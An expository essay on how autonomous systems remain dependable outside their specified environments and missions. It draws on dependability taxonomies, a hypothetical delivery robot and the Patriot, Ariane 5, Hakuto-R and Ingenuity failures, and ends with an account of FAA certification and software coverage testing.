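# Dependability of autonomous systems outside their specified environments and missions

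## What dependability means when the specification runs out

Dependability is justified trust that a system will deliver its service and not cause unacceptable harm. Computer engineers adopted the word in the 1980s as a common term for reliability, safety, availability and related properties, typically for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. Autonomous systems complicate dependability because they choose their own actions. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, a paper by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, defines a system as autonomous if it selects and carries out actions by planning, execution control, situation recognition or diagnosis, sometimes with learning as well. Planetary rovers and museum guide robots both meet this definition.

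Engineers design, test and approve an autonomous system against a written specification of what it must do, in which environment and for which mission. Eventually the system meets conditions or tasks that the specification doesn't cover. Whether people can still rely on it then, and what relying on it would mean, depends first on how a few terms are defined.

### The terms, and a robot to try them on

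A hypothetical delivery robot travels on wheels along the pavements of a small town. Its specification requires it to carry a sealed parcel of up to ten kilograms from a depot to any address within two kilometres in under 60 minutes, using pavements and marked crossings, in rain and hail. It must go round obstacles, keep working if one of its two cameras fails, and stop and call an operator if it finds no route. The specification does not cover standing water or the parcel's contents.

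The *environment* is everything outside the robot that interacts with it, including weather and terrain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also includes the people who maintain and use a system, the infrastructure that supplies it with information and power, and intruders. The robot's environment therefore includes the pavement, the dispatcher at the depot and the satellite signal the robot steers by. The *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving, is narrower. It is the set of conditions in which the designers meant an autonomous function to work. For the robot, that means pavements and crossings within two kilometres of the depot, including in rain and hail.

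The *mission* is the task that an operator deploys a system to do, with its goals, duration and limits. Here, it is to deliver one sealed parcel to one address within the hour. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) describes the European robotics roadmap's scale of dependability, which runs from 0 to 7. Level 4 is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up functions in a controlled order. Level 5 is task dependability, and level 6 is mission dependability. On this scale, a robot can apparently be trusted with single tasks before it can be trusted with a whole mission.

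Dependability is usually specified with numbers. The first contract for a new American air traffic control system allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and the new contract of 1994 allowed five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues cite the case as an example of requirements set too high without justification. For the delivery robot, one late parcel in fifty might be tolerable, but one injured pedestrian a year would not be.

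### Failure as departure from correct service

The usual starting point is the account by Avižienis and colleagues. A system's function is what its makers intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. Service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a failure is the event in which it stops being correct. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. For example, a cracked seal on a robot (fault) lets in damp that corrupts a wheel-speed reading (error), and the robot swerves off the pavement (failure).

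Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. Under the original one, a system is dependable if people have good reason to trust the service it provides. An alternative definition is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The alternative was introduced because real systems do fail, and somebody has to decide when a system has failed too often to count as dependable. Both definitions require people to be able to tell correct service from incorrect service.

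A written specification alone cannot settle whether a system has failed. The taxonomy measures failure against the system's function and treats the specification as a description that may be wrong. A robot can comply with every line of the document and still do something its users find unacceptable. The specification then had a fault, perhaps an omission, which people may notice only from the consequences. The paper concedes that failures "can be subjective and disputable". Judging failure by function is sensible, but it mostly shifts the question from what was written to what was intended. It works when somebody had an intention about the case that the document failed to record, but quite possibly nobody had one about a flooded street.

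An older standard definition, which the same paper quotes, limits dependability to defined operating and environmental conditions over a defined period. Under that definition, a robot outside those conditions is neither dependable nor undependable. The definition is tidy, but it doesn't help someone who is relying on the robot to deliver a parcel in those circumstances.

Laprie later tried to extend the concept in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, which defines resilience as the "persistence of dependability when facing changes". He sorts changes by nature (functional, environmental or technological), timing (from seconds to years) and prospect (foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen). His examples of unforeseen change are drastic shifts in what users request and new types of threat. Slides from the 2007 *Second Open Workshop* of ReSIST, a European research network on resilient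 computing, quote a similar idea from a 1985 preface, which calls a computing system robust if it can still deliver service beyond its normal domain of operation. The slides add that resilience does not rule out failure.

Resilience is the right property to want, but defining it as the persistence of dependability leaves the same gap. If the street floods and the robot turns for home, we can judge whether its dependability persisted only if we already know whether turning for home was correct. *How Resilient is your computer system?* proposes the more checkable criterion that a system is resilient when changes do not invalidate its dependability mechanisms. An engineer can test whether the robot's obstacle detector still works over water, but a working detector does not settle what the robot ought to do next.

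### Correct beforehand, acceptable afterwards

Bishop, Carvalho and colleagues (2011), in *Resilience is More Than Availability*, complain that researchers use resilience, robustness and survivability to mean different things. Lussier and colleagues mention a list of seventeen definitions of robustness collected by the Santa Fe Institute. They read all such definitions as claims about delivering correct service despite possibly adverse situations, and sort them by whether the claim covers any situation, only adverse situations, or only the adverse situations that the specification names. They use the term extra-tolerance for correct service in adverse situations beyond those named, which is the claim that matters once the specification has run out.

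Taken strictly, robustness in this sense includes fault tolerance. For robots, the LAAS group separates the two by where the problem lies. Robustness is correct service despite adverse conditions in the environment, such as an unexpected obstacle. Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own hardware or software, such as a dead sensor. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Duplicate units, majority voting and returning to a saved state all deal with faulty components, but they do little for a robot whose parts all work and whose map is out of date. Even design diversity, in which separate teams build several versions of the same component, starts from one shared specification, so every version can inherit the same omission.

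Extra-tolerance involves *correct* service in a situation that the specification does not mention, so it is unclear what standard makes the service correct. Lussier and colleagues use the taxonomy's definition, on which correct service implements what the system is intended to do. But as with the flooded street, there may have been no intention to implement. It helps to use two standards at different times. From here on, *correct service* has the narrower meaning of behaviour that matches the specification, a standard that people fix before the system runs. *Acceptable service* is behaviour that people judge, after the event, to have been good enough in a situation that the specification did not cover.

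A verdict given afterwards cannot guide the robot when it reaches the water, and it depends on who gives it. The customer, the operator and a pedestrian splashed by the robot may well disagree. A robot that drives blindly through a flood and happens to miss an open manhole has also delivered acceptable service, but its luck is no reason to trust it more. Still, the alternatives seem worse. If correct service were the only standard, much of what a system does outside its specification would go unassessed. Calling every good outcome correct would in effect rewrite the specification after each trip.

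### The flooded street and the medicine

Ten minutes into a parcel run, the robot reaches a street under twenty centimetres of water from a burst main. It is clearly still within its mission. The street is better read as outside the specified environment, since nobody who wrote the specification had such flooding in mind. This is arguable, because a flooded pavement is still a pavement and a literal reader could place it within the operational design domain. If the specification had set an explicit limit of, say, three centimetres of water, the robot would have faced a known boundary, and its designers could have decided in advance what it should do there.

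If the robot turns round and reaches the address by another street in 55 minutes, it has met every requirement, so the service is correct. Since nobody specified floods, this is extra-tolerance as Lussier and colleagues define it. If the detour takes 80 minutes, the service is incorrect, but the customer, who has seen the street, finds it acceptable. If the robot instead goes through the flood water, arrives after 40 minutes and hands over a soaked parcel, the service is correct by the letter of the specification, which does not require a dry parcel, but the customer sends it back. On the account of Avižienis and colleagues, this is a failure that has exposed an omission in the specification.

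Then the town closes the flooded roads to vans, and the dispatcher asks the robot to take insulin to a resident on the dry side of town. The robot is back in its specified environment but outside its specified mission. Physically, almost nothing has changed, since it is still moving a small box from one door to another. *Dependability of Autonomous Mobile Systems* (Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin, 2008) gives a formal definition of a mission that helps identify the difference. It models a system as a triple Σ = (*T*, *W*, *B*), where *T* is the time axis, *W* is the signal space (the quantities the model tracks) and *B* is the set of trajectories *w*: *T* → *W* the model allows. A mission is one trajectory *w*ₘ in *B*, and the system is dependable over a period if it can accomplish *w*ₘ throughout that period.

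If *W* contains only the robot's position, an insulin run and a parcel run to the same door at the same speed are the same trajectory, and so the same mission. If *W* also includes the cargo's temperature, the two runs require different trajectories. Insulin has to stay cool and the robot has no cooling, so on a hot day the required trajectory lies outside *B*. Rüdiger and colleagues see no sense in setting a system a mission that it cannot by definition accomplish, so the insulin run is then not a mission for this robot. The boundary of the mission therefore depends partly on which quantities somebody chose to model.

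The cargo also matters, as well as the temperature, because a robot with the same failure rate can be dependable for parcels but not for medicine. Whether it is dependable depends on how frequent and severe its failures are, and on what people will accept. If one delivery in fifty is late, that is a nuisance for parcels but could put a life at risk for insulin. The taxonomy would call the late insulin delivery a catastrophic failure, meaning one whose harm exceeds the benefit of the service by orders of magnitude.

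Neither of the LAAS terms, robustness and fault tolerance, obviously describes what it would take to carry the insulin well, because nothing in the environment is adverse and nothing in the robot is broken. Laprie's scheme fits better, since an unexpected new request is an unforeseen functional change.

If the resident lives beyond the water, the robot is outside both its environment and its mission, and each problem makes the other harder to handle. Turning back was fine when the robot carried a parcel, but it may be the worst choice when the cargo is insulin. Rüdiger and colleagues draw a region *S* around the admissible trajectories and call a system safe as long as it stays within *S*, even if it has left *B*. Parking on high ground would normally fall within *S*. Engineers call this kind of stable stopped state a minimal risk condition. But the engineers had parcels in mind when they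 drew *S*, and a robot parked with somebody's insulin on board is not obviously safe. By the next morning the water has drained and the robot is delivering a parcel again, so it is back within its specified environment and mission.

### Faults, attacks and rare conditions

A robot with one dead camera on that dry street is faulty but still within its specification, which requires it to carry on with the other camera. The specification also covers hail, even though the town may see it only once in five years and the robot may never have encountered it in service. If the robot stops working when hail falls, that is incorrect service, however rare hail is. How often a condition arises doesn't determine whether the specification covers it, and floods, which it omits, may well be more common in this town than hail.

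Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault, meaning one caused with intent to harm. It usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. A vandal who transmits false satellite positions to the robot is attacking it. The specification should name the classes of fault to expect. If it had named false positioning signals, the robot would have to deliver correct service despite them. It did not, so this attack is also outside the specification. The flood involves no malice but can do damage in a similar way. Water gets in through an unsealed motor housing, much as the false signal gets in through a receiver that does not check its source. Once the water is in, the robot is faulty as well as outside its specified environment, and it needs fault tolerance as well as robustness.

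The dispatcher's request is the hardest thing to classify. In the taxonomy, one class of faults covers wrong decisions by operators who act deliberately and without malice to overcome an unforeseen situation. According to the taxonomy, people often recognise such faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. An inquiry will probably call the request a fault if the insulin arrives warm, but nobody will if it arrives cool and on time.

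## How systems come to operate outside their specification

The delivery robot ended up outside its specification in two ways, through a changed environment (the flood) and a changed mission (the insulin). There are at least two other ways this could happen. The robot's owners could sell it unchanged to a hilly seaside town, an environment its designers never considered. Or the people who wrote the specification could have defined its limits badly in the first place, for instance by including rain but not mentioning the puddles it leaves.

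These routes overlap. A new mission often takes a system to new terrain, and reuse tends to expose gaps in the specified boundary that were harmless in the old setting. Separating the routes is still useful because different people can act on each. Operators choose the mission, engineers who take over an existing design choose where to reuse it, and specification writers set the boundary. Designers cannot control the weather, so they can only prepare for it.

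Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, take it as certain that both an autonomous system and its environment will change after a regulator approves the system. They also cite a warning that safety analysis is "likely to break down completely" when people use a system in a way its designer did not anticipate. In this section, changes in the system itself, such as a sensor drifting out of calibration, count as faults rather than as a fifth route out of specification.

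### The York list of out-of-context situations

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out a method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. Stage 7 of this University of York guidance deals with systems that leave their operational domain model (ODM), its term for a written description of the operational design domain. It lists six situations in which this may happen:

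1. The environment or context changes suddenly and without warning.
2. The system fails to recognise the boundary of the ODM.
3. The boundary is poorly defined or ambiguous, or has itself changed.
4. The system does not recognise the boundary within an acceptable time.
5. The system recognises the boundary but cannot hand over to another function or an operator, so that continuing autonomously is the safest option.
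6. The system takes too long to leave autonomous mode, where "too long" may mean seconds or minutes.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate sudden change with a road vehicle that meets a flash flood it could not have anticipated. They illustrate an ambiguous boundary with a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. When rain turns to sleet and then to snow, there is no clear moment at which the robot leaves its ODM.

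Sudden change and poor definition match two of the four routes. The other items on the list explain why a system that has already crossed the boundary keeps operating autonomously. It may have detected the boundary late or not at all, or it may have been unable to give up control. Detecting the boundary is a separate problem that can arise whichever route took the system outside.

The list does not include a changed mission or reuse elsewhere. "Context" in the first entry could be stretched to cover a new mission, though the accompanying example is a flood. The omission is understandable because Hawkins and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment, so on paper a new application or a new place calls for a new argument. But people don't always notice that they have changed either one. In the four accidents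 below, people moved a system, a piece of software or a mission into different conditions, rather than the environment suddenly changing around the system. Four well-documented accidents can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a list made up mostly of boundary problems is incomplete.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery guarding the nearby air base never engaged it. The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for the US Congress.

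The Army had specified Patriot for Europe, where it was to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Crews would move it often to avoid detection and run it for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, both the goal and the duration of the mission changed. Batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. Alpha Battery, the one at the air base, had been running for over 100 hours.

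When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate the range gate, the region where the object should appear next. The computer then processes only what the radar picks up inside that region. An error in time moves the gate away from the missile.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to multiply the count by 0.1 to obtain seconds. In binary, 0.1 never terminates (0.000110011001100...), so a computer with short registers has to cut it off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value had 23 binary digits after the point. The clock error after 100 hours follows:

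- 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, so truncation keeps 838,860 and drops 0.8.
- Each tick is therefore short by 0.8 ÷ 2²³ seconds, or about 0.0000000954 seconds. As a fraction of 0.1 this is exactly 2⁻²⁰, roughly one part in a million.
- A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks.
- The total error is 3,600,000 × 0.8 ÷ 2²³ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

This agrees with GAO, whose table puts the resulting shift in the range gate at 687 metres. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the missile would cover only about 575 metres in that time, so the table's figure is apparently based on a higher speed. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours, when the shift was 137 metres.

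Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer was switched on. If both times are short by one part in a million, their difference is too, and the error is trivial. According to Skeel, programmers had modified the old software to handle fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but did not insert it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. Skeel doesn't name the people who told him this, and GAO's account does not include it, but it does explain why a tiny relative error mattered. If he is right, an old, harmless inaccuracy became dangerous because the software was only partly adapted to its new mission.

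Tests within the original specification would almost certainly have missed the problem. After one hour of operation, the gate shifts by 7 metres for a Scud and by less for an aircraft, because the shift is proportional to the target's speed. A 20-hour run against simulated Scuds would have exposed it, but there was no reason to plan one for a battery meant to move every few hours.

Data from actual use exposed the Patriot's clock error in time for the Army to act. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the radar's range gate after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for that long. They released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they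 warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. GAO found that they had not used the Israeli data to work out when the system would become ineffective. A simple calculation would have shown that the shift would reach 50 per cent, enough to make the system ineffective, after 20 hours. A crew that knew this limit could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

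According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not installed at Alpha Battery until after the attack. Both accounts may be true if the tape spent two days in transit within the country.

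### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

Flight 501, the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, is the standard example of reuse. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the launcher's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as that of the unit already flying on Ariane 4.

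The code that failed aligned the measuring platform before lift-off and did nothing useful in flight. On earlier Ariane models, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a hold late in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with earlier models.

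The alignment calculation produces a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. On an Ariane 4 trajectory, the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 37 seconds into the sequence.

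The conversion then raised a software exception. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, so the standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. As it failed, the active unit transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. At about 39 seconds, aerodynamic forces broke up the launcher, which triggered its self-destruct system.

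Both of Ariane 501's reference units were still working when they switched themselves off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blames a culture in the Ariane programme of dealing only with random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and using its twin makes sense if the unit breaks by chance, but not if both run the same code and that code receives a value it can't handle, because both working units are then lost. The Board thought the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude.

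On flight 501, the launcher followed the trajectory its designers had planned, but the reference unit's specification did not cover that trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave out the Ariane 5 trajectory data. A system can therefore be within its specified mission while one of its components operates in conditions that nobody has checked. The specification also failed to declare the restrictions that followed from the way the code worked, and this omission led to an accident when the code was reused. The Board wanted to make such declarations mandatory for every mission-critical device.

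The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. Their target of 80 per cent for the processor's maximum workload discouraged them from protecting all seven, and they reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin. This held on Ariane 4 for the horizontal bias, one of these three. The code contained no reference to the reasoning, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

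The supplier rigorously tested the reference unit against its own specification, and exposed it to harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to produce, but testing against that specification would not have revealed the fault. A test against the launcher's specification would have, and the Board describes how to do one on the ground, using simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation. The project ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the real reference units. It had planned to connect the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because they were considered fully qualified already. The other reasons concerned precision and timing. The Board accepted all the reasons as technically valid but thought the decision carried a definite risk. After the accident, engineers ran the reference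 unit's software with the actual trajectory data and reproduced the failure.

### Hakuto-R, 2023

In 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, after a late change to the mission. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres on 26 April, Japan time, and slowed as planned to under one metre per second in an upright position. Its software calculated that it was at the surface, but ispace (2023) later established from the flight data that it was about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell. It hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second, according to the trade publication SpaceNews.

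The lander estimated its altitude from its inertial sensors and also measured it with a laser rangefinder. As it crossed the rim of Atlas crater towards a landing site inside, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the rangefinder correctly registered a sudden increase in altitude. A software filter rejected any measurement too far from the estimate, on the assumption that the rangefinder was broken, and the software ignored the rangefinder from then on. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was a deliberate choice to protect the lander against sensor failure. Neither ispace's release nor the SpaceNews report explains why the final error was 5 kilometres when the drop was only 3. The inertial estimate may have drifted once the rangefinder no longer corrected it.

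As on Ariane 5, a safeguard against hardware failure discarded the output of equipment that worked. The filter would probably have been sensible over flat ground, where a jump of 3 kilometres is almost certainly a malfunction. ispace had originally planned to land on flat ground in Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters, and Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company tested that landing extensively. It moved the site to Atlas after the critical design review of February 2021, the formal check of the finished design, to increase the benefit to itself and its payload customers. Mehta dates the choice to a month before the launch of December 2022, while ispace says only that it came after the review.

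Changing the landing site also changed the environment, because it altered what a working altimeter would report during the descent. Simulated landings could have revealed the problem only if they covered the new route, and ispace admits that the ones it ran did not adequately include the terrain on the approach. The American company Draper wrote the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame on ispace's behalf and linked the failure to the requirements ispace had given Draper. This looks like the easiest of the four accidents to have prevented, since the crater rim was known and ispace could already simulate landings.

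ispace modified the software for its second lander, Resilience, and Ujiie said before the attempt that the company had also chosen the approach to the site carefully, as Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports. Resilience made a hard landing on 5 June 2025, the date given in LROC's *ispace Mission 2 SMBC x HAKUTO-R Venture Moon Impact Site*, a page from the team behind the camera on NASA's lunar orbiter. ispace's first statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Ispace's Resilience Spacecraft Likely Crashed, Marking the Japanese Company's Second Failed Landing*, pointed to delays in the laser measurements of distance to the surface, which probably kept the lander from slowing down enough. The company's chief executive said at the time that the cause was not clear. A delay like this could come from a faulty instrument or from conditions beyond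 what the instrument could handle, so the first statement does not place the crash on any of the four routes.

### Ingenuity, 2021–2024

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter went beyond its mission plan because it worked well. Its makers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) planned up to five test flights on Mars over 30 days. It made 72 over almost three years, and the last one, on 18 January 2024, destroyed its rotor blades. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) summarizes the main findings.

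Ingenuity navigated using camera images of the ground. According to NASA, its software predicted where rocks, ripples and other recognisable features should appear in the next image, compared this with where they did appear, and used the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude. The designers had flat, pebbly terrain in mind. *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) gives the intended flight time as about 90 seconds. Over ground without recognisable features, the software could not make the comparison it needed to correct its estimates.

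By its 72nd flight, the Ingenuity helicopter was in a part of Jezero Crater full of steep, almost featureless sand ripples. The flight was a short vertical hop to 12 metres. Ingenuity began to descend 19 seconds into the flight, and at around 20 seconds its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Investigators at JPL think it most likely came down with too much sideways speed, struck the slope of a ripple, and pitched and rolled so fast that all four blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip. They accept that other scenarios also fit the data.

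Testing within the specification would not have revealed the weakness, because the navigation system worked on pebbly ground, and the first five flights went well. A test over bare sand might have revealed it. The limitation was known, since it followed from how the navigation worked, but JPL considered the system more than sufficient for the five flights originally planned. The mission later expanded into conditions where the system's underlying assumption no longer held.

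Ingenuity had survived a serious navigation problem before. About 54 seconds into its sixth flight, in May 2021, a glitch disrupted its navigation, but the helicopter stayed on its planned route and landed safely. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* attributes the safe landing to software that stopped using camera images just before touchdown, a precaution JPL had taken in case dust from the rotors obscured them. The same precaution didn't help on the last flight, presumably because the velocity estimate had gone wrong higher up.

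Ingenuity's 70th flight, in December 2023, crossed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground the helicopter had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The helicopter crossed it safely, but its navigation still had no good substitute for visible features, and the next patch of sand might offer fewer of them. An operator could easily have concluded from this success that sand was manageable.

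Calling Ingenuity undependable would be harsh, since it had met the goals of its original mission years earlier and most people would judge the extra flights to be very good service. But its 71 safe landings were evidence mainly about the ground it had flown over. They tested the rotors, batteries and control software repeatedly, but tested far less often its ability to land where its camera had almost nothing to track.

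## What conventional testing and certification establish

Ariane 5's reference unit passed rigorous tests against its specification, then failed on a trajectory that the specification did not include. Such testing is still a large part of why people trust airliners, and aviation regulators have built a careful system around it. Following one aircraft function through that system is the easiest way to see what it can establish.

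### One function, from intention to approval

A thrust reverser redirects a jet engine's exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Its intended function is to deploy when the pilot pulls a lever while the aircraft is on the ground, and otherwise to stay shut. The design used here is invented and much simpler than a real one, but the rules are those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

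The central rule is 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers equipment and systems on large aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the current text, in force since 26 September 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, describes one way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others.

The manufacturer has to establish the conditions in which the reverser must work. An older version of the rule, which the regulations site CustomsMobile reproduces, covered "any foreseeable operating condition". The current version refers to "the airplane operating and environmental conditions". Under the circular, these include the normal limits in the flight manual, any changes to them that emergency procedures allow, and outside conditions that an aircraft is likely to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and rain. But the FAA caps the severity of those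 outside conditions at the levels set by certification standards and precedent.

Engineers then work out what would happen if the function failed, and assign each failure condition to a class. The worse the class, the rarer the failure has to be:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
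| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew overloaded, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

For a thrust reverser meant only for use on the ground, the manufacturer can either show that the aircraft could fly on and land safely with the reverser deployed in the air, or assume that it could not. Under the second option, deployment in flight counts as catastrophic, so it must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is.

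In the invented design, one lock holds the reverser shut and an electronic controller opens it. A broken lock goes unnoticed until mechanics check it. If locks break once in a million hours and mechanics check them every 1,000 hours, the chance that a lock is already broken is at most 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻³. If the controller wrongly commands deployment once in a million flight hours, the chance of an unwanted deployment is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit.

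The rule also limits each failure in this kind of pair: the hidden failure to a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the second failure to a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. If both were at their limits, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is too high, so at least one part has to do better. The manufacturer must also show that adding more protection would be impractical, which would be hard here because a second lock is an obvious addition.

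Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the probability of both only if the failures are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that rule, the failures of Ariane 5's two inertial reference units, which ran the same code, would have counted as a single failure.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ each. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a single condition at the limit should occur 0.06 times in the life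 of the fleet, and a hundred such conditions should occur about six times in total. The FAA does not treat these figures as accident-rate goals, and the rates of real failure conditions are presumably often well below the limit. The FAA also will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Requirements, tests and code coverage

These rates describe parts that break and provide little information about design mistakes, because a wrong line of code gives the wrong answer every time the same inputs arise. Engineers once looked for such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. For complex, integrated systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical, and allows *development assurance* instead. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where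 a failure would do more harm.

Two industry documents describe most of this work. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers software. Under ARP4754, engineers turn the intended function into requirements, check that the requirements are complete and correct (validation), and check that the design meets them (verification). One requirement for the reverser might be that the controller commands deployment only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the aircraft is on the ground. The controller cannot sense "on the ground" directly, so the engineers define it as weight on the wheels or wheels spinning above a set speed.

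DO-178C sorts software into five levels, from Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to Level E, for software with no effect on safety. The reverser's software would normally be Level A. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

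The reverser's decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for Level A coverage:

| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheel speed. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes, so each condition affects the outcome. If the programmers had added code that no requirement called for, these measurements would probably have exposed it, because no test would have reached it.

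Coverage cannot expose a missing requirement in the same way. Suppose the aircraft touches down lightly on a flooded runway. Its wheels slide over the water without spinning, and the wings still carry most of its weight. The controller receives the same inputs as in test 3 and keeps the reverser shut, as required, while the aircraft runs out of runway. The code is correct and fully covered, but the definition of "on the ground" is wrong, and engineers could have found that mistake only by questioning the requirement.

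The regulator approves one particular design. The manufacturer needs convincing evidence that catastrophic failures should not be expected in service, and that evidence applies to aircraft built to the approved design and operated and maintained under approved procedures. If the manufacturer changes the design, it must at least assess how the change affects the safety assessment. It may use evidence from a similar system, but it must identify the differences and explain why the other system's service history applies. For Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, those differences included the trajectory.

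### The premises behind a certificate

A certificate therefore means that if operators use the design as approved, in the conditions the engineers considered, the failures the engineers identified should be acceptably rare. The flooded runway shows how much this depends on a complete specification. Engineers also have to know how severe the conditions in the operating environment get, and sometimes how often they occur. For example, the FAA does not require manufacturers to consider a single failure combined with an extremely remote weather condition, but someone must first establish that the condition is extremely remote.

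Behaviour must also stay fixed after approval. A reverser easily meets this condition because its logic changes only when engineers change it. A system that kept learning in service would drift from the design the regulator examined, perhaps without anyone deciding it should.

The certification scheme depends on the operator throughout. The hazard classes are based partly on how much a failure adds to the crew's workload. In its safety analysis, a manufacturer may also rely on a pilot's response to a failure if the warning is recognisable and the response needs no exceptional skill or strength. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If specialists judge the task reasonable, the analysis can assume that the crew performs it.

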